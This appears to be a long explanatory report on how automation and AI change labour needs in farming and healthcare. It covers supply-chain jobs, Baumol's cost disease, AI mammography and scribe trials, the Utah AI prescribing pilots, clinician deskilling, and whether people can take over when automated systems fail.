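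Still, farmers have a strong reason to use fewer of these workers. They have to pay at least a minimum rate set by the government, provide housing and cover travel from the worker's home country. *H-2A Use Reaches a Record, Delays Mean More than Ever*, from the American Farm Bureau Federation, the country's largest farm lobby, puts the cost of a late arrival at $300 to $400 per worker per day, before housing, travel and meals. The lobby wants the programme to run more smoothly, so it has an interest in a high figure, but a grower with ripe fruit can't wait long for someone to pick it. Hundreds of thousands of approved positions suggest that, for many crops, machines are still too expensive or too clumsy to replace people, though higher wages or better robots could change that.

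### Work that moved off the farm

Some of the work a farm saves through automation moves to its suppliers, such as the people who build its tractors and refine its diesel.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a farm needs 10 hours of labour to produce a tonne of grain. After buying a harvester, it needs only 2 hours, a fall of 80%. Building and repairing the harvester takes 4,000 hours of work over its lifetime, in which it harvests 2,000 tonnes, so this work adds 2 hours per tonne. Supplying its fuel and spare parts adds another hour per tonne.

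| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the farm, per tonne | 10 hours | 2 hours |
| Extra work elsewhere, per tonne | 0 hours | 3 hours |
| Total | 10 hours | 5 hours |

The labour requirement has therefore fallen by half, not by 80%. If the harvester wore out after 500 tonnes, building and repairing it would add 8 hours per tonne, bringing the total to 11 hours. The farm would look more efficient, but producing the same grain would take more total labour than before.

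Hueth, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Agricultural Supply Chain*, estimated how many people work to supply American farms. They traced what farms bought in 2017, then what the suppliers bought, and so on back along the chain, and found about 1.56 million US jobs. Of these, 889,000 were at farms' direct suppliers, such as makers of tractors and animal feed, and 673,000 were further back, such as at firms that made steel for the tractors. Together these workers earned nearly three times as much as employees on farms and ranches.

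In 1950, by the government's count, about 9.9 million people worked on American farms, which produced around a third as much as they do now. There are now 2.6 million farm jobs, so by a rough calculation the number of workers per unit of output has fallen by about 91%. Adding the 1.56 million supply jobs brings the current total to about 4.2 million and makes the fall about 86%.

This comparison is very rough because it combines different years and surveys, and counts jobs instead of hours. It leaves out foreign workers, although imports made up almost a tenth of the value of what farms and their suppliers used. It also leaves out everyone who supplied farms in 1950, which makes the fall look smaller than it was. But these errors would have to be very large to change the answer. Much of the work moved to factories and refineries, but producing a tonne of food still takes far fewer people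 than it did in 1950.

Getting food to the people who eat it also takes workers. Kassel counted 22.1 million US jobs in farming, food and related industries in 2022, about 10.4% of all employment.

| Part of the food chain | Jobs in 2022 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Farms | 2.6 million | 12% |
| Restaurants, bars and other food service | 12.7 million | 57% |
| Food and drink shops | 3.3 million | 15% |
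| Other related industries, such as food manufacturing | 3.5 million | 16% |

Much restaurant work replaces unpaid cooking at home rather than farm work, and restaurants hire more staff when people can afford to eat out more often. Kassel counted 10.8 million food service jobs in 2012, nearly 2 million fewer than in 2022, while the number of farm jobs barely changed. Most people could still eat if every restaurant closed, but many could not if every lorry driver and warehouse worker stayed at home.

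An even broader count, from the American Farm Bureau Federation, includes more than 24 million people who work directly in the food chain, including those in transport and distribution. It adds another 24 million jobs in industries that support the food chain or benefit from its spending. This second number could include people whose income depends on farmers but whose work isn't needed to produce food, such as a barber who cuts farmers' hair.

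Nearly 1.3 billion people, or about two in five workers worldwide, worked in the food chain in 2022, according to the FAO. About 70% of these workers in Africa and Asia worked on farms, compared with 32% to 45% in the Americas, Europe and Oceania. Between 2000 and 2022, agriculture's share of world employment fell by about a third while the share in off-farm food jobs stayed at around 13%, so most of the share that agriculture lost went to work unrelated to food.

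### Where the farm workers went

In rich countries, a small farm workforce can feed a large population well. In 2024, fewer than one in fifty American workers had a job on a farm, and households spent 12.9% of their budgets on food, including meals out. Most Americans have long been able to eat even though farmers don't need their labour.

This counts against a crude version of the argument about human necessity, in which any industry that stops needing people also stops serving them. Farmers sold food to townspeople because townspeople had money, not because farms needed them as workers.

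Most people who left farming still had an income because they found other work. The USDA Economic Research Service (2014) describes labour moving from farms into manufacturing in the 1950s and 1960s, when the fall in farm labour was especially important. Others went into shops, offices and hospitals, and their children often did better than they had. The change was much harder for some. When mechanical pickers took over the cotton harvest in the American South, many Black sharecroppers lost their work and their homes and had to start again in distant cities.

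Higher pay in the towns also drew people off the land, which gave farmers who could no longer find workers a reason to buy machines. Part of the fall in farm employment therefore came from people taking better jobs rather than being replaced by machines. A worker who leaves for a factory job is in a much better position than one who leaves because there is no farm work left.

The worry about AI rests on the assumption that the next group of displaced workers won't be able to move to other jobs. A farmhand who lost his job to a tractor in 1955 could learn to build tractors, because building them still took human workers. If AI could run the farm, the tractor factory and the factory's accounting office, there might be no comparable job to move to, and horses displaced by engines would be a closer comparison. The history of farming doesn't show whether AI will reach that point. It also doesn't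 show how people without wages would get food, because most former farm workers kept earning wages.

Farm work offers some evidence about how well people do while they are needed. American fruit growers depend heavily on their pickers, yet in 2024 farm workers below supervisor level earned on average about 60% of the equivalent wage outside farming. In 2020–22 about 42% of hired crop workers had no legal permission to work in the United States, which makes it risky for them to complain about their employers. A grower who needs forty pickers in June may be able to replace any of them, and may need none in December.

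A shortage of labor has helped farm workers somewhat. The USDA Economic Research Service found that farm wages rose by 1.9% a year above inflation in the decade to 2024, faster than the average since 1990, as growers reported that workers were harder to find. Growers had always needed people to pick fruit, but pickers gained because there were fewer of them to hire.

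## Has automation reduced the number of people needed to provide healthcare?

Farming needed fewer workers as it mechanised, but healthcare has kept adding workers through decades of new technology. It employed around 8 million Americans in 1990 and employs about 18 million now, or roughly one in nine people on a payroll. In 2025, healthcare companies added more than 387,000 US jobs while all other employers together cut more than 270,000, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026).

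Other industries hired more in 2026, but healthcare still accounted for more than a third of the jobs created through October. REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* reports that healthcare added 17,000 jobs in November, down from a monthly average of 30,000 over the previous year. Many of the new jobs involve in-person care. Of the 42,000 healthcare jobs added in October, 16,000 were in hospitals and 11,000 in home care, according to El Cronista's *The U.S. added 165,000 jobs in October* (2026).

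England's healthcare workforce has also grown. The hospitals and community services of its National Health Service employed about 1.2 million people in 2015 and about 1.5 million in 2025, a rise of around a quarter, while the population grew by less than a tenth.

There are more than 70 million health workers worldwide, and the World Health Organization's (WHO) *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes* projects a shortage of 11 million by 2030. WHO lowered its projection from 18 million in 2016 to 10 million by 2022, but progress has since slowed. Devex's *‘It will collapse’* says that low- and middle-income countries will be hit hardest. WHO measures the shortage against the care people need, not the number of jobs on offer, so a country can be short of nurses while trained nurses are out of work because the government can't afford to hire them.

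None of these figures measures how much work it takes to treat one patient. If a hospital treats twice as many patients with 50% more staff, it employs more people but needs a quarter less labour per patient.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol explained how an industry can employ a growing share of a country's workers simply because other industries automate faster.

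Suppose an economy has 100 workers, with 50 making goods in factories and 50 providing care. Each produces one unit a day, and people always want one unit of care with every unit of goods. Engineers then double what each factory worker can make, but a nurse still takes as long as before to wash and dress a patient. If everyone kept the same job, the economy would produce 100 units of goods a day and only 50 of care. Workers therefore move into care until the two match again, with about 33 people in factories and 67 in care, producing about 67 units of each.

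Now suppose AI removes 30% of the work in each unit of care. Some care workers can go back to the factories, and the economy settles at 42 people in factories and 58 in care, producing 83 units of each. If c is the work needed for one unit of care and g is the work needed for one unit of goods, the share of workers in care is:

c ÷ (c + g)

| | Work per unit of goods | Work per unit of care | Share of workers in care |
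|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Factory productivity doubles | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |
| AI then removes 30% of care work | 0.5 | 0.7 | 58% |

AI has removed 30% of the work in care, but the number of care workers has fallen by only an eighth, because people use some of the savings to get more care. AI would have to remove half the work to bring care's share of workers back to 50%. If factory productivity doubled again while AI removed the 30%, that share would rise to 74%.

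The "disease" is the rising cost. When factory workers produce more, their employers can pay them more, and hospitals have to raise wages too or lose their nurses. In this example, an hour of nursing now costs twice as many goods as before, although the nurse does the same work. People aren't poorer, since the economy now produces a third more goods and a third more nursing.

The fixed proportion between goods and care is an assumption that wouldn't hold for every product. When farms became more productive, people couldn't eat ten times as much, so workers left farming. Demand for healthcare has been much less limited. As populations have grown older and richer, they have tended to want more care per unit of goods, which would push care's share of workers even higher than in the example.

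The healthcare workforce can therefore grow even if AI saves labour in every hospital. Trials of particular tasks are a better guide to how much labour AI saves than the size of the workforce.

### Reading mammograms

The strongest evidence comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, because one may miss a cancer that the other sees. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could identify the women for whom one radiologist would be enough.

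Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or screening with AI (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*). In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for radiologists to check. One radiologist read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

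AI reduced the number of mammogram readings by 44%. Radiologists using it found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the group screened without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. When two radiologists read every mammogram, screening 1,000 women takes 2,000 readings. A 44% cut leaves 1,120, so about one in eight mammograms still had two readers.

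Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some of them might never have caused harm. The researchers also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a screening that didn't detect them and the next one, or within two years if there is no next one. If AI had made radiologists careless, interval cancers should have become more common.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, an estimated reduction of 12%. The plausible range ran from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. This met the standard the researchers had set in advance, which was to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the range includes no change. Screening with AI detected a larger share of cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and correctly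 cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, the same as double reading.

The 44% reduction in readings is large, and patients did at least as well. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and reading them is only part of a breast clinic's work. Women with suspicious results need more scans and sometimes a biopsy. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found that radiologists called back 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Finding more cancers also means more patients to treat now, though treating a small tumour may save a lot of work later.

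In an article by AJMC, a medical publisher, the trial's lead author, Jessie Gommers, said radiologists could use the time saved for other clinical work, which might shorten patients' waits.

### Taking notes

Doctors spend a large part of the day writing up visits. AI scribes record the conversation and draft the note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. The scribes have spread quickly, but the time savings in randomised trials are modest.

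The trial in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two AI scribes or to their usual way of working. Over two months, doctors using Nabla cut their time on notes by 9.5% relative to the control group. Those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so these averages probably understate the time saved when a doctor uses one. Doctors also reported that the notes occasionally contained significant errors.

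A University of Wisconsin trial gave 66 clinicians access to an AI scribe at different, randomly chosen times. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that time spent on notes fell by an average of 21 minutes and work outside working hours by 30 minutes. Burnout fell by 20%. The health system has since expanded from 66 licences to more than 600.

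The gains look smaller in ordinary use. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a study of five American hospital systems that compared more than 1,800 clinicians who used AI scribes with 6,770 who didn't. Users spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, a fall of 10%, and saw one extra patient every two weeks. The clinicians weren't randomly assigned, so those who chose a scribe may have differed from the others. The 32% of users who used a scribe in more than half of their visits saved about three times as much time on documentation.

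If thirty doctors each save 16 minutes, they save eight hours in total, which is one doctor's working day. A clinic can't easily use this to employ one fewer doctor, because each doctor saves only a few minutes at the end of the day. It could book more patients instead, but a commentary on the study, quoted in The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, warns that hospitals could waste the benefit this way when doctors could use the time to give better care.

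The doctor also still has to check the notes the software writes. In a 2026 comparison using five recorded cases, raters who didn't know who had written each note gave higher marks to notes by people than to notes by 11 AI scribes, according to EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds*. If the software made fewer mistakes, doctors could spend less time checking, but the consultation would take as long as before.

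### Renewing prescriptions

A scribe helps a doctor with a task. In Utah, several companies are trying to remove the doctor from a task altogether.

In January 2026, Utah let an AI system from a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression (*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). The system checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, then asks about side effects and changes in health. It can renew a prescription for up to 90 days or pass the request to a doctor, but it can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

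Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors who reviewed these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time. The AI sent the other 28% of requests to a doctor. Doctors thought this was right in 69% of those cases and too cautious in the rest.

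If the system ran without review at these rates, doctors would still handle 28 of every 100 requests. The company can adjust the system to approve more, but this could let through more patients who should see a doctor. The results come from a small number of cases judged by Doctronic's own doctors, and agreement between doctors doesn't show what happened to patients. The state has started an independent review.

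Doctronic's prescription renewal programme still relies on doctors. In July, the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). In October, a doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy (Origo, 2026, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?*). In the next phase, doctors would check 10% of cases.

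A newer programme goes further. Since October 5, 2026, an app from Nolla Health has written first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels after analysing a scan of the patient's face. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, checks the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after the app has sent them, and then checks at least 10% once a month. Most patients would by then get a prescription that carried a clinician's name but that no clinician had read.

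Prescribing acne creams is a sensible place to start because mistakes rarely do much harm. It is also one of the easiest parts of medicine to automate, so success there would be weak evidence that AI could safely treat a confused 80-year-old who takes nine drugs.

### What happened to radiologists

In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Hinton had helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and radiologists spend much of their time looking at images, which these methods handle well.

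Ten years later, radiologists are in short supply. American hospitals offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, a record. The Mayo Clinic, which uses a great deal of AI, had more than 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than in 2016. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated in its 2024 census that Britain had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed.

Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, that he was thinking only of image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The MASAI results support this to some extent, since AI can now do part of what the second reader did. But people who took his advice would have missed a well-paid career and left hospitals with even fewer radiologists.

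He went wrong partly by treating one task, interpreting images, as the whole job. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient should have, carry out biopsies, and discuss results with surgeons and patients. A study of Canadian hospitals found that radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI halved that time, it would free about 18% of a radiologist's day. Meanwhile, doctors have kept ordering more scans, so hospitals have needed more of the work that AI doesn't do.

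This history is strong evidence against predictions that a job will disappear as soon as AI can match people at its best-known task. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do all of a job's tasks, because no hospital has had such a system.

### Why hospitals keep the staff

If AI saves a hospital 1,000 hours a month, the hospital could dismiss people, but there are several reasons why it might not.

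The simplest reason is that patients are waiting for care. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) cites a projected US shortage of up to 86,000 doctors by 2036 and an average wait of 26 days for an appointment in major cities. Up to 500,000 people in Utah lack adequate mental healthcare, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, radiologists' workload is expected to grow as guidelines extend breast screening to women in their forties and early seventies. A screening programme that cut its readings by 44% could use some of the freed time to read these women's scans and keep all its staff.

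But the amount of unmet demand depends on who pays. Many people who need care can't afford it, and a clinic with a long waiting list may still cut staff if its income falls.

The law can also require a person even when a machine does the work. American laws generally let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* explains that Utah needed a special scheme to set these laws aside, and that it agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct rules against Doctronic as long as the company kept to its contract. The state's medical licensing board asked for the programme to stop, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to preserve oversight by doctors.

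The labour needed for a legally required check depends on how carefully people do it. Suppose a doctor needs three minutes to renew a prescription and one minute to approve an AI's recommendation. The AI then saves two-thirds of the time. If the doctor rereads the whole record, the AI may save nothing. If the doctor clicks "approve" without looking, it saves nearly all three minutes, but the patient loses the protection the law was meant to provide.

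Much of healthcare is also physical. A nurse helps a man with a broken hip out of bed, changes his dressing, notices that he is paler than yesterday and persuades him to eat. Software that writes her notes gives her more time for this work but doesn't do it for her. A good deal of recent hiring was in hospitals and home care, which require a lot of this work.

Finally, patients may want a person to treat them. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2023, 60% of American adults said they would feel uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose and treat them. Patients in the Wisconsin trial liked the AI scribe because their doctor spent less of the visit looking at a computer.

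### Which of these limits could better machines remove?

Physical work is the clearest example of healthcare work that a sufficiently capable robot could do. Surgical robots have been common for years, but they don't replace surgeons, who control nearly all of them by hand.

In 2025, Axel Krieger's team at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had performed part of a gallbladder removal on its own. The researchers trained it on recordings of people operating on pig gallbladders and written descriptions of each step. They tested it on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. Each time, it had to find the duct and artery, place clips on them and cut between the clips, a sequence of 17 tasks. It succeeded all eight times and corrected many of its own mistakes, though it worked more slowly than an expert surgeon.

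This result is impressive because gallbladders vary in shape, so the robot couldn't just repeat the same movements. But the organs came from dead pigs, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. People had also done the earlier parts of the operation. A robot would need to be able to cope with a torn artery before a hospital could use it without a surgeon present.

Even then, replacing the surgeon would remove only one member of the team. An anaesthetist keeps the patient asleep and breathing, nurses prepare the instruments and count the swabs, and other staff look after the patient on the ward. Some of their work may be harder to automate than the surgery, which takes place in a bright, tidy room on a patient who lies still. Home care may be harder too. A carer may have to help a frightened woman with dementia into a bath in a narrow bathroom, where a robot strong enough to lift her could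 hurt her.

Governments decide who may prescribe or operate, so more capable AI wouldn't remove legal limits by itself. It could give governments reasons to change the law, especially if trials showed that human review added cost without making patients safer. Utah has already waived its rules for several companies. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes an agreement with one of them, August AI, under which doctors would move from checking each refill in advance to checking afterwards. Somebody would still have to pay when an AI harmed a patient, but that could be the company that sold it or its insurer. Governments might still keep doctors involved so that they keep up the skills needed to treat patients when the software fails.

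Unmet demand protects jobs only as long as extra care takes extra staff. A clinic that sees 200 more patients a week has to hire nurses if each patient needs an hour with one, but it doesn't have to hire anyone if AI can examine and treat them all. In Baumol's example, care kept most of its workers because AI removed only 30% of the work. If AI removed 90% and factory productivity stayed the same, care's share of workers would fall to about 17%, even though people would receive much more care than before.

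Patients might still want human company even if machines were perfect at medicine, because medical skill doesn't make a machine a person. But a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300, while Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, excluding medicine. Many people would be happy to use the app for spots and still want a person beside them when they were dying. That person might be a nurse or a paid companion, but in many cases it would be a relative, who wouldn't be counted in employment figures.

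## Could people take over again if automated systems failed?

Hospitals, farms and power companies rely to some extent on manual fallback, meaning the staff, skills, supplies and procedures that let people continue a service when its automated systems fail. Keeping doctors employed won't help much in an emergency if they have forgotten how to work without the software.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to weaken people's ability to take over when it fails. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated the tasks they knew how to specify and left the rest to the operator, including emergencies.

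Suppose a plant has 500 faults a year and ten operators, so each operator deals with about 50. A new control system then handles 99% of the faults. The remaining five are those its designers couldn't work out how to automate, and each operator now deals with one every two years on average.

Skills fade without use. Bainbridge writes that an experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of watching a screen, an experienced operator may have lost that skill. The operator will also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

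An operator who takes over in a hurry may also have to act without knowing what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens, so watching more closely isn't a solution. The control system can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a cold store slowly leaks refrigerant, its controller can run the compressor harder, and the temperature will look normal until the compressor reaches its limit.

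Bainbridge suggested letting operators of automated plants take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was too risky. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would get so little practice at work. She also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running plants manually, and that their successors would never have those skills.

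### Do doctors get worse after using AI?

Bainbridge's argument drew on research about factory operators and pilots. The best-known test of whether something similar happens to doctors who use AI comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients tend to prevent more cancers.

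*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed the colonoscopies in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 before the study.

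Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

If AI caused the whole fall, the doctors missed adenomas that they would previously have found in about 60 of every 1,000 patients. But Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that this extra work might have affected the results.

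The fall was also largest at the clinic that started with the highest detection rate, where the rate dropped from about 40% to 28%. A clinic with an unusually high rate over three months will often have a lower one over the next three, whether or not it buys new equipment.

The results from the days with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they had found before they had it. If their only problem was carelessness without AI, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before its introduction. A change in patients or workload could have lowered both figures. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that some trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using it.

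The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per patient hardly changed. The study is a reason to test for skill loss, but it can't establish that AI caused the decline.

Later results are more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

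| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before they first used it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage, so the result for that group is less certain.

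The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would make sense if doctors who expect help simply look less carefully. But the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much.

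*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Three years of extra experience could have hidden some loss of skill, but the doctors' skill clearly did not collapse.

### Skills that people never learn

All these doctors had learned to do colonoscopies without AI. Someone who learns with AI from the start may have no earlier skill to return to. Qazinform's *AI tools may weaken professional skills over time, studies suggest* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had just done, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI-assisted group had particular trouble finding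 errors in code, a skill they would need if the assistant made a mistake.

Qazinform also mentions a study of longer-term effects, which one quiz can't measure. The accountants in the study had used automated software for more than a decade, and when they lost it, many had forgotten how to do some routine tasks.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade is more optimistic. He once worried that young surgeons who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

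His example shows that people can sometimes safely lose an old skill because the new method becomes reliable enough. It is less reassuring about failures that make the new method unavailable altogether. For example, a surgeon who can fix every complication with a robot but has lost the old skill can't operate if the robot has no power.

### Going back to paper and hand tools

Hospitals return to paper fairly often, but researchers know more about what goes wrong than about how well it usually works. *Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) examined 76 patient-safety reports linked to computer outages at a group of American hospitals. In 46% of them, staff had no backup procedure or did not follow the one they had. Nearly half of the reports concerned laboratory work, where a paper result can easily go to the wrong ward. Staff file these reports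 when there is a problem, so the 46% doesn't show how often backup procedures fail across all outages.

In the ransomware attacks described earlier, patient numbers recovered within two to three weeks. Some of that recovery came from repaired computers, so it doesn't show how quickly staff adapted to paper.

There is little comparable evidence about farming. Trials of farm robots measure how many hours the robots save, but they don't usually test how well farmers manage without them after a year of use.

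Cuba is a rough test of what happens when a country loses the use of its farm machinery. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Cuba could no longer import most of the fuel, fertiliser and spare parts its farms had used. Farmers went back to ploughing with oxen and roughly doubled the number of working animals during the 1990s. But this took years, and meanwhile the average person's food intake fell by about a third. Cuba had also lost much of its imported food, so forgotten skills don't fully explain the hunger. It still had older farmers who knew how to work with oxen, which many industrial countries no longer have.

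### Enough people, tools and supplies

If automated systems failed, people could take over only if there were enough of them, since even a highly skilled nurse can't run a ward alone. They would also need tools that work without computers and enough supplies to last until normal production resumed.

In *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025) estimated the smallest workforce that could meet basic needs in the United States. Several of the researchers work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. The team imagined a disease so deadly and contagious that most people stayed at home, and asked who would still have to go to work during the first three months.

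They started from the 55 million Americans whom governments classed as essential workers during COVID-19. For a low estimate, they assumed restaurants and shops would close and workers would deliver food to people's homes, which left 5.7 million food and farm workers. They counted every essential water worker, half of those in energy and telecommunications, and a fifth of those in healthcare. With the other necessary jobs, the total came to about 14 million. A broader definition, which included all farm and healthcare workers, gave 45 million. Their central estimate was 27 million, or about one in six American workers, with a plausible range of 14 to 48 million.

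These people would be keeping today's machines running. Doing the work without those machines would take far more people. American farms now use about 8% as much labour per unit of output as they did in 1948. At the 1948 rate, the work of today's 2.6 million farm jobs would need roughly 30 million people, more than Mulhall and colleagues estimate for all vital services together. The comparison is rough because farmers would keep some improvements, such as better seed, which would lower the number needed, but farmers in 1948 already had tractors, and losing those would raise it.

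The total also doesn't show which small groups of workers are hard to replace. ALLFED warns that one infection in a power station's control room could send a whole shift into quarantine, and that an energy company without a good plan could run out of operators within weeks. Even thousands of unemployed office workers couldn't replace them if none knew how to run the station. Companies could train spare operators in advance or house the existing ones at work, as some did during COVID-19.

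People taking over would also need tools that still work when the automated system fails. A pharmacist may know how to fill a prescription by hand but have no printed list of the patient's other drugs. Bainbridge recommended that plants show their most important readings on directly wired displays, so that operators could still see them if the computer failed. The hospital equivalent might be a printed summary of each patient's allergies and medicines, which staff would have to update every day to keep it useful.

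Food reserves give people time to arrange whatever else they need to take over. Switzerland, a country of about 9 million people, requires companies that import or produce staples to hold reserves of foods such as wheat, rice, sugar and cooking oil. These reserves cover about three to four months of normal consumption. If half the usual supply kept arriving, a four-month reserve would last eight months.

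### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, managing road traffic or running critical digital infrastructure. They also include medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale, and software that looks for growths during a colonoscopy would normally need one. Food production isn't on the list of critical infrastructure.

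Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, ignore or reverse their output, and stop them safely. The design must also help overseers stay aware that people tend to trust automated advice too much. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties have not started yet. The EU had planned to apply them to critical infrastructure in August 2026 and to medical devices a year later, but an amendment in July 2026 moved the dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

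The Act doesn't specify how often overseers must practise doing the work themselves. A hospital could train a doctor to understand an AI system and authorise her to overrule it, but without regular practice she could gradually lose the ability to judge when to do so.

Other laws deal more directly with breakdowns. An EU directive requires critical organisations, including hospitals, large food companies and utilities, to assess their risks at least every four years and take steps to withstand them. ALLFED says it is unclear whether these assessments will cover extreme pandemics. American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must test their emergency plans twice a year, but practising for a hurricane may teach them little about working without their records.

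### Can an overseer step in?

An overseer has to notice a fault, work out what is wrong and act before it does serious harm. If a cold store starts to warm, a technician who takes half an hour to find the cause can probably save the food. A patient whose ventilator stops has only minutes, so a nurse needs a loud alarm and a hand-operated pump beside the bed. Some failures in a power grid spread within seconds. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would work against failures this fast, and that engineers shouldn't build the system if they couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

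People who have time to correct an automated system don't always do so. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists could ignore the suggestions, but many followed them even when they were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct assessment 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 45% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the rate fell from 80% to 20%.

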